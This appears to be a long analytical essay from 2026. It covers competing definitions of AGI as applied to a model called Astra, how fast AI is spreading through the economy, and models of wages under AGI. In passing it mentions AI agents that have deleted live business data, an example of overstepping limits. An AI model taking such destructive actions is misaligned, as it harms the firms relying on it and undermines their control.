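10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

A panel that both men accept will decide. The tasks can't go to ten completely separate systems, but the rules allow tailoring of up to roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The mathematics task requires success on all 20 papers.

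Marcus, one of the bettors, thinks Astra meets only one or two of the ten criteria, according to an anonymous summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. That count seems a little low. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post, judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of 2025, and the discussion there credits Claude Opus 4.5 with probably passing the coding task. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof are further evidence on the fourth and tenth tasks, though neither is conclusive. Despite his low count, Marcus's first impression was that Astra looked "pretty impressive", as quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

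Even if Marcus's count is right, it doesn't show that Astra isn't AGI. He and Brundage agreed that passing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that passing fewer would rule it out. By their description, ordinary adults might manage only four of the tasks, two more require experts, and the other four test the limits of the most capable people. A system would have to pass at least two of those last four to reach eight, which almost no human being could do. Forrester also objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

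Forrester also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate to a harder test, because Marcus co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires AI only to match a well-educated adult. But the bet is older than both Astra and that definition, so he didn't invent the harder test in response to the model.

### The ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues

Hendrycks and colleagues base their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They divide general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

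| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained between the two models. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which is the most serious gap. This ability includes remembering the gist of a film and applying a person's corrections in later conversations without a reminder. Retrieval, a separate ability, covers recalling stored knowledge without making things up.

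The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no model later than GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, but other results give some idea of how Astra would compare. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. This wouldn't raise its total above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. Most of the room for improvement is in memory, vision and speed. An assessor would also have to decide whether notes that Astra saves and rereads count as long-term memory, which could add up to 10 points.

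The table below applies several definitions to Astra. Most of the verdicts are judgements from incomplete evidence.

| Definition | What it requires | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Doing things nobody directly trained it to do | Yes, as earlier language models did |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Yes for the games in ARC-AGI-3, unknown for most skills |
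| Huang, in March 2026 | Ability to create a $1 billion company | Not shown |
| OpenAI Charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown, and its freelance results count against it |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten varied tasks | Probably not |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Probably not, mainly because of memory |
| Amodei | Beating the best people in most fields and at all remote work | No |

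Much of the disagreement comes from treating breadth and skill as the same thing. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas requires only breadth, while Amodei also requires extraordinary skill.

### How should the scores be combined?

A definition with several criteria needs a rule for combining them, and the rule can decide the verdict. Suppose an AI scores 95 out of 100 on four abilities and 10 on a fifth:

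- Arithmetic mean: (95 + 95 + 95 + 95 + 10) / 5 = 78
- Geometric mean: (95 × 95 × 95 × 95 × 10)^(1/5) ≈ 61
- Minimum: 10

With a pass mark of 70, this AI would pass by the arithmetic mean and fail by the other two rules.

The arithmetic mean makes sense when work divides into separate tasks and a weakness in one doesn't harm the others. If each ability covers a fifth of an office's tasks, and the scores are success rates, the AI can do 78% of the work and people can do the rest. Measures of task coverage work this way.

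The geometric mean is a better summary than the arithmetic mean when every project needs all the abilities. If the scores are the chances of getting through five independent stages, the AI will finish only about 8% of projects (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10). An AI with a 61% chance at every stage would finish the same share, so the geometric mean of 61 describes the first AI's usefulness much better than the arithmetic mean of 78 does.

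Using the lowest score makes sense when nothing can compensate for a failure. A pilot who navigates brilliantly but can't land shouldn't get a licence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, applies something like this rule to Astra. He told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. But this rule is a harsh test of general intelligence. One faulty measurement can decide the result, and adding abilities to the list can only lower the score. Many people would fail too, including any well-educated adult who can't keep a beat, since Hendrycks and colleagues' hearing test includes rhythm.

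Marcus and Brundage count passes instead. If the pass mark were 90, the AI in the example would pass four abilities out of five, and the count would be the same whether its fifth score was 10 or 89. Counting passes allows for a few gaps, as most people's idea of intelligence does, but doesn't show how bad they are.

The rule also affects which scores a developer has reason to improve. Raising the weak score from 10 to 20 adds two points to the arithmetic mean, but about nine to the geometric mean and ten to the minimum.

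Hendrycks and colleagues add up their ten scores, which is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean. GPT-5's total is 57, but the geometric mean and minimum of its scores are both zero because it scores zero on storing long-term memories. The choice of rule affects how close an AI appears to be to AGI, but not whether it meets their definition, since a total of 100 requires full marks in everything. A system could reach 90 and still be unable to store any new long-term memories, so lowering the threshold to 90 would change the definition a great deal.

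### Who gains from a verdict?

Nvidia, Huang's company, sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and his post promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Marcus publicly asked whether this gave Huang a financial incentive to declare AGI. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day, so any benefit wasn't immediate. OpenAI also has an interest, since it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Marcus has a bet and a reputation as a sceptic to protect. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but as Aguilera Briones argues, a definition is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from a particular verdict.

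For several years, a great deal of money in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether AGI had been reached. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the agreement back to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI arrived, so OpenAI could gain if AGI was declared early, and Microsoft if it was declared late.

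The Charter's definition was too vague to settle a dispute on that scale. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information reported the following year, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold made some commercial sense, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

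In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI trigger from their contract on April 27, 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI will make capped payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Both Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) take that phrase to mean the end of the AGI clause. Because the contract now used fixed dates instead of a test of what AI can do, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era four months later without raising any question about it. Microsoft may even have been pleased, since it now profits from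 OpenAI mainly as a major shareholder, according to The Decoder.

### A single label or a profile?

One alternative is to publish a profile of a system's abilities instead of judging whether it is AGI. The ten scores of Hendrycks and colleagues already form such a profile, and Fortune (2026) describes a Google DeepMind paper that also divides intelligence into separate domains. Marcus and Brockman could probably agree on most of a profile of Astra, which would show excellent mathematics, quick learning in simple games, poor results on freelance projects and large unknowns, such as how much it would improve over six months in a job.

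A regulator who receives a profile of ten scores still has to decide how much each one matters, which brings back the problem of combining them, perhaps with less public scrutiny. Companies can also advertise their best scores and ignore the rest. Aguilera Briones points out that regulatory triggers and contractual rights can't operate until someone defines the category they refer to. OpenAI and Microsoft could use dates instead because they mainly needed certainty about money, but a government that wants to act when AI becomes dangerous can't, because nobody knows when that will be.

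A better solution is to publish the profile and set separate thresholds for particular decisions. OpenAI already does this for some risks. Astra was the first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI could respond to this without deciding whether Astra was AGI. According to Axios, it slowed the release for more safety testing and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

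OpenAI wrote this threshold and also judged whether its own model had reached it, so making a threshold narrow doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who can revise it. The expert panel in the Microsoft agreement would have provided some outside verification, but the companies dropped the clause before the panel had an AGI claim about Astra to judge.

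## What counts as broad diffusion, and how fast could it happen?

Most people can't use everything GPT-6 Astra can do, because OpenAI gave only trusted testers access to the model's strongest cyber capabilities. Even without such limits, powerful AI could exist for years before most workplaces made much use of it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through access, adoption, regular use and the reorganisation of work around it. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy usually assume broad diffusion, but people apply the phrase to very different levels of use.

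### Five stages

It helps to separate five stages:

1. Access: people can get the AI at a price they can afford, and their employer and government allow it.
2. Adoption: they use it at least once in some stated period.
3. Intensity: they rely on it for a certain share of their work.
4. Reorganisation: firms change jobs, procedures and products to suit it.
5. Economic effect: output, prices, wages or employment change by enough to measure.

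Suppose 80% of workers have access to an AI, half of those use it, and it does 20% of the users' work. If users and non-users do equal amounts of work, the AI does 8% of all work:

Share of all work = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08

If 80% of workers have access to AI, half of them use it, and those users hand over 20% of their work, a journalist could truthfully report that AI has reached 80% of workers, 40% of workers or 8% of work. Giving everyone else access, with the same habits, would raise AI's share of work only to 10%. If the existing users handed over 60% of their work instead, it would rise to 24%.

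The calculation covers only the first three stages. AI could do 8% of work without any effect on output, for example if checking the results took up all the time it saved.

The stages don't always happen in order, since some employees evidently start using AI before their employer does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function.

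### How many firms use AI?

The main official figure for AI use by US businesses comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses and contacts each one every 12 weeks. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

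The bureau then changed the question to cover AI "in any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording, since the old question had missed uses such as marketing, administration and finance. Joining the two series would make the change in wording look like a surge in adoption.

Adoption has risen steadily under the new wording, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The bureau has since changed the question again because of an executive order on terminology. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the latest version, which asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%,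 so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys only firms with at least ten employees and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any technology on a given list. The list in Statistics Netherlands' *AI technologies* (2025) includes speech recognition, text mining and autonomous vehicles, so a firm can count as an AI user even if it has never used a chatbot. By this measure, 20.0% of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. Rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Rates vary even more by industry. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports rates above 60% in information and communication, and generally below 12% in construction, transport and hospitality.

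These figures seem to put Europe level with the United States or slightly ahead in 2025, but surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States. Economists at the St. Louis Fed think the wording of the firm surveys makes them misleading. Five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. If US firms followed the same pattern, the 7% that used AI for production in early 2025 would imply that 34% used it for any purpose, twice the share the Census Bureau found when it broadened its question. A list of specific technologies may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget.

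Other American figures are much higher. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with separate surveys of workers and senior executives. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment data from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses.

| What the figure counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU firms with at least ten employees that use a listed AI technology | 2025 | 20.0% |
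| US firms that used AI in any function in the last two weeks | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| US workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

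One reason for the differences is that most firms are small but most workers have large employers. Imagine ten firms, one with 91 employees and nine with one each. If only the large firm uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 91% of workers have an employer that does. In the US, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of the workforce. They are also the most likely to use AI. In the latest average of Census results, 40.7% of them use it, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees.

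Allen thinks these differences in sampling and counting are the main reason for the gap between 18% (the Census figure at the end of 2025) and 78%. I doubt they explain most of it. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by employment, adoption rises from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. Allen's other explanations probably matter a lot too. People who answer the Census survey may report only substantial uses of AI, and executives may feel pressure to show that their firm is keeping up.

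The Ramp and McKinsey samples aren't typical of all firms. The Ramp result covers only businesses in Ramp's transaction data, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as "more than half of all businesses". More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

### Differences between countries

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product at all during a given period. According to its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), the company starts with anonymous data on the use of its own products and adjusts for differences such as the market share of each kind of device. The world figure was 16.3% in the second half of 2025. It reached 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese summary of Microsoft's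 latest report. Singapore was at 64.3%, South Korea at 40.6% and the United States, which ranked 21st in the world, at 33.0%.

Microsoft stresses that the gap in AI adoption between the richer "Global North" and the poorer "Global South" is widening. It grew from 10.6 percentage points in late 2025 (24.7% against 14.1%) to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026 (28.8% against 16.2%). But adoption grew at a similar relative pace in both regions, so the North's rate only rose from 1.75 to 1.78 times the South's.

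Anthropic's Economic Index measures use of its own model, Claude, rather than the number of users:

Usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the world's working-age population

On Anthropic's index of Claude use, a score of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as its population would suggest. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. India ranks second in the world for total use, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, but its score is low because its population is so large. A low score can mean that people in a country use little AI or that they prefer another company's model.

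Neither company's figures should be taken as exact. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 30.2% of Italy's working-age population used AI in early 2026. The EU's survey found that fewer than 20% of Italians aged 25 to 64 had used generative AI in the previous three months. The EU figure leaves out people under 25, who use it more, and Microsoft's figure is probably more recent, but these differences may not explain the whole gap.

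### Shallow use and early reorganisation

Even where people have adopted AI, most of them use it lightly. In the worker survey that Allen cites, 41% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

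If the 41% of US workers who use generative AI spent an average of 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week using it, that would be about 1.5% of all working time, far below the adoption rates that make headlines. AI could be doing more than 1.5% of the work, because an agent can do in minutes what takes a person hours. These surveys also predate the strongest models of 2026.

Firms' use is narrow as well. Of the American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it only to help people with tasks, not to replace any of their work. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of small and medium-sized EU firms surveyed used AI or "algorithmic management", a term that also covers ordinary scheduling software. Most of those using it described their use as limited and experimental.

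There is some evidence that companies are reorganising around AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved changing roles and workplaces to suit the AI. Anthropic itself has gone much further. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so employees now build tools to monitor the agents. Hiring managers have started to put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise. The study shows that an organisation can change quickly, though few other companies have such technical staff or such a strong reason to use Claude.

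Economic effects are still hard to find in surveys of firms. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. Another 2.3% said it had raised employment and 2.0% that it had lowered it. About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, finds that AI adoption is associated with higher labour productivity in Europe. But Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms are also more likely to use AI, so part of that association may exist because higher productivity leads firms to adopt AI.

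### Three views on speed

Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. In his interview with Patel, he described two fast exponential trends, one in what models can do and a later one in how widely people use them. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's revenue, which grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025.

Amodei gave the example of Claude Code, which any developer can set up easily but large companies adopt many months later than start-ups do. Their lawyers have to approve it, and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, then explain to managers how 3,000 developers will switch over. The company also has to change permissions and rewrite old software that doesn't work with Claude Code. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come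 one or two years after powerful AI, or five at the very most.

Patel replied that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people blame slow adoption when the AI can't do the job. He argued that AI should be much easier to take on than a person. It can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share what they know. Recruiting people is risky because the employer can't be sure who is good, whereas a firm that has found one good AI can hire as many copies as it likes. Yet companies still hire people, and pay them over $50 trillion a year in wages. Patel concluded that AI must lack something people have, and his main candidate was the ability to learn on the job.

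Amodei and Patel disagree less than it seems. Amodei said he didn't believe that AI was "basically at AGI" yet, and that everyone in Washington would know if a "country of geniuses" existed. Patel accepted that diffusion would cause a slight slowdown, but objected to people saying that the capabilities are already here and only adoption is missing.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer delay. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" divides AI's spread through the economy into four stages: capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan illustrated the stages with software in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). Models got better at programming, companies turned them into coding agents, and developers are now learning to use the agents well. Adaptation would change the industry itself. For instance, firms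 might make their own software instead of buying it. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software.

Both men describe AI as "normal" but compare its importance to that of the industrial revolution. Narayanan limits this description to a future without a discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause, though he doubts that self-improvement alone would put everyone out of work.

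### Electricity, computers and AI so far

Electricity is the best example for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Factories once had a single large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric power source and kept the rest, which brought little benefit. The large gains came from sending power to wherever a machine needed it, which let owners arrange the factory around the assembly line. By Narayanan's account, the change took 40 years because it required new layouts, new training and new ways of hiring people.

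However, much of the delay in electrification had physical causes. An owner with a working steam-powered factory had good reason to wait until the building or machinery wore out before switching to electricity. An insurance office doesn't have to rebuild to use AI. The comparison is much closer for work that would need robots or new laboratories.

The spread of computers fits all three views to some extent. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, about 15 years after the IBM personal computer came out. That was faster than electricity, which fits Amodei's view, but much slower than the spread he predicts for AI. Some of the delay came from firms having to reorganise, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But the computers of 1995 were also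 far better than those of 1981 and connected to each other, so some of the delay came from missing capability, which fits Patel's.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI's early adoption the fastest in history, and notes that AI builds on electricity, internet connections and computers that people already have. This supports Amodei on access and adoption, but opening a chatbot on an existing phone is about the easiest kind of adoption.

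Adoption by firms looks slower in the Census figures. The share of US firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in the 46 weeks to early October 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will reach 80% in a little under seven years. If it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it will take about five years. Both estimates cover only the adoption stage. Anthropic's revenue could grow much faster than the share of firms using AI because existing customers can buy more.

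Firms have become better at predicting their own adoption. TechInformed (2026) describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by only 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual share was slightly higher.

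Patel's argument explains shallow use better than uneven use. Danish and Romanian firms can buy much the same models, but Danish firms are eight times as likely to use AI. Differences in industry and language must account for some of that gap, but missing capability can't easily account for all of it. The St. Louis Fed's economists also found that differences in workforces and in how firms are managed explain much of why American workers use AI more than European workers do.

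On shallow use, however, Narayanan partly agrees with Patel. He suggests that people who try AI and have little success may know something about its limits that the AI industry doesn't. If so, an executive who uses AI for 90 minutes a week may have learned exactly what it is good for. Narayanan's team at Princeton tested models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes whether models succeed consistently and whether they can detect their own failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

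Powerful AI would change this argument, because it could do much of the work that slows adoption. AI that can do anything a remote worker can could rewrite the old software, fill in the security forms and train the staff. New firms could build themselves around it from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to change. I therefore expect reorganisation to take years rather than decades in most office work, though the evidence from Anthropic and a few dozen of its customers is thin.

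Other delays would remain. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, however quickly AI designs the drug. Amodei also uses medicine to show how much the delay can vary. Covid vaccines reached most people who wanted them in about a year and a half, while the world has had a polio vaccine for more than 50 years and still hasn't eradicated the disease.

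### What could keep powerful AI from spreading?

The company that builds powerful AI may not release it. It might consider the model too dangerous, as OpenAI did with some of Astra's abilities, or it might prefer to use the model to develop the next one while competitors have no access to it. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from an internal model more capable than any model its customers could use.

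Computing power could be an even tighter limit. In a modest version of Amodei's "country of geniuses", one million copies work around the clock at ten times human speed. Each copy works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so together they do the work of about 42 million people. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so this would add only about 1% to the supply of labour. At 100 times human speed, it would add about 12%. Such an AI could transform scientific research while most firms were still waiting for access to it.

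Developers can't remove this limit quickly, partly because data centres take a year or two to build, so they have to order computing power before they know how much they can sell. Amodei said that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and the company could order computing power to match. But if it did so and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, the company would go bankrupt. So even a developer that is confident about its technology will probably buy too little computing power for the fastest growth it can imagine.

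When computing power is scarce, the price of AI rises and it goes to whoever can pay the most. A drug company might outbid a thousand schools. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI, whatever its price. Adoption is also lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after allowing for income and internet access.

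Governments can restrict access too. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A government that saw powerful AI as a military asset might extend such rules to the models, or to foreigners who use them over the internet. Countries without their own developers would then need another government's permission to use powerful AI.

Finally, firms with access to AI may still be afraid to use it because they could be liable for what it does. Narayanan says companies that rushed to automate have run into this problem, for instance when an agent deletes live business data. He argues that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without people, and handling high-stakes tasks. In the EU survey, only 2% of firms fully automated decisions. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but a hospital would still want to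 know who is liable for the rest.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. This weakens several of the limits above. The developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and a government can do little to stop it from crossing borders. Many companies can sell access to the same model, which pushes its price down towards the cost of computing. A bank that won't send customer records to an outside supplier can run the model on its own machines.

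If open-weight models stay a year behind the best closed ones, a company that refuses to release powerful AI delays its spread by about a year, unless developers stop publishing the weights of models that capable or governments prevent them from doing so. Either might well happen, since users can remove a published model's safety restrictions and nobody can recall the weights.

Open weights don't increase the supply of chips, so a small firm may be free to download a very large model but unable to afford to run it. Open weights can also make the liability problem worse, because a firm that modifies and runs its own model may have no supplier to share the blame.

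### Should diffusion be part of the definition?

I think a definition of powerful AI should leave out diffusion. If it required broad use, a system would stop counting as powerful AI when its maker withdrew it, even though its abilities hadn't changed. The definition would also exclude a system if a laboratory secretly ran millions of copies of it to design weapons or better AI. Governments would particularly want to know about that case.

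The best argument for including diffusion in the definition is that AI has no effect on wages or output if nobody uses it. But a forecaster can address this with a separate condition for broad diffusion, which should specify the stage, the threshold and the population. For example, the condition could be that AI does at least 30% of paid work, measured by the hours the same work took people in 2025, in countries that together have at least half of the world's workers. The economy in the earlier example, where 80% of workers have access and AI does 8% of the work, would be far below that threshold.

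## What would change if powerful AI were available across the economy?

If powerful AI spread widely enough to do most paid work, the economy would probably grow faster, but forecasts of annual growth under fast AI progress range from about 3.5% to 30% or more. How workers would fare depends only partly on growth, because most of the new income could go to whoever owns the computers.

### An economy that runs on computing power

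*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the long run of an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The paper defines AGI as knowing how to turn computing power into any kind of work people do, including physical work done through machines. This makes it feasible to automate all of that work, but people may keep some jobs because the computing power needed to replace them has better uses.

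Restrepo divides work into *bottleneck* and *supplementary* work. If the amount of bottleneck work doesn't keep increasing, either the economy stops growing or the value of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, science and national security. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics, can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, and its price won't rise without limit.

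The argument about output has three steps:

1. Computing power keeps growing, but the supply of human skill doesn't. If only people did some bottleneck task, it would hold back the rest of the economy, and its value would rise until it was worth using computers for it. So computers eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task.
2. From then on, a worker in one of these tasks simply adds to what the computers produce. Having the worker is like having a bit more computing power, namely the amount it would take to do the same job.
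3. If all work is bottleneck work, output is therefore:

Output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

Here A is the output per unit of computing power. The second term in the brackets is fixed, so once the first is much larger, output grows at about the same rate as computing power. Supplementary work adds to output but doesn't change the growth rate.

The second step determines wages. Suppose an hour of an accountant's work takes ten units of computing power, and each unit could produce $4 of goods elsewhere. Employing the accountant for an hour then frees $40 worth of computing power. No employer will pay more than $40 an hour, because AI would be cheaper, and competition between employers keeps pay from falling below that. People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than the value of the computing power needed to replace them, since otherwise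 firms would automate those jobs too.

Labour's share of income then shrinks even if nobody takes a pay cut. If computers and workers contribute equally at first, workers get half of all income. After computing power has doubled ten times, they get about 0.1%.

Building enough computing capacity for AI to do the work of the world's 3.6 billion workers could take decades. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so today's computers match at most 100,000 brains. Capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. At that pace, matching those workers' brains would take roughly 40 to 60 years. AI could be able to do their work much sooner if it needs less computing than a brain to do the same job.

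Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If a group of workers cut themselves off and worked exactly as they used to, they would produce as much as before, so employers in a competitive market have to pay the group at least that much. But this result applies to workers as a whole, so accountants could lose while nurses gain. It also fails if land or energy is scarce, because the group would have to outbid data centres for them.

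How wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and pay changes smoothly. If chips are plentiful but algorithms still need to improve, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. People with the last skills that AI lacks may then earn very high wages for a while, until a new model can do their work and their pay drops suddenly.

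In a second version, AI also does science, which improves technology. Each unit of computing becomes more productive, so output grows faster than computing power. Wages rise too, though Restrepo says little about this. If computing power grew by 20% a year and this raised technology by 10% a year, output would grow by about 30% a year and wages by about 10%, but labour's share of income would still tend to zero. Growth is fast but doesn't become infinite.

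These results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that enough computing can replace any worker, even a therapist whose patients value human contact. If people insisted on humans for even one kind of bottleneck work, the value of that work would keep rising with the economy, and labour's share of income need not vanish. The second is that computing power grows without limit. The model takes that growth as given and leaves out how the necessary power stations would get built.

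### Competence and coordination

Restrepo's model has workers and computers but no organisations. Imas, Koh and Legg, who work at Google DeepMind, add firms in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) and find that the effect of AI depends on which of its abilities improve. They distinguish *competence*, which is skill at particular kinds of task, from *coordination*, which is how well an agent works with others.

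One example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while writers score 1 at coding and 9 at writing. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding score and average writing score, so weakness in either skill lowers it sharply. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. A human team can therefore beat an AI that is better than the average person working alone.

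Coordination determines how large a firm should be. Output per worker rises at first as people specialise, then falls as they spend more of their time dealing with one another. It peaks at:

Best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the firm's average coordination score. With c at 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6 workers. With c at 0.96 it is about 43, and with 0.99 it is 174, so near 1 a tiny improvement makes a huge difference. Competence isn't in the formula at all. More skilled workers produce more in a firm of any size, but they don't make a larger firm worthwhile.

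Above 1, the formula no longer applies because there is no best size. Each new member adds more to colleagues' output than it takes away by using their attention, so a bigger firm is always more productive, and one giant AI firm can undercut all others until it runs out of customers. Imas and colleagues think copies of an AI might exceed 1 because they can share their complete working state and pursue a single objective, which people can't.

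The paper defines four kinds of AI and places each in an economy with one very large market and one small niche market. Pay is measured in units of the cost of running one AI copy.

| Kind of AI | Task skills | Coordination | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the average person's, but not above the best human's on every task | At least the average person's, below 1 | Everyone keeps a job at lower pay |
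| Supercompetent AI | Above every human's | No higher than 1 | Specialists earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48 |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best human's on every task | Above 1 | One giant AI firm takes the large market, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
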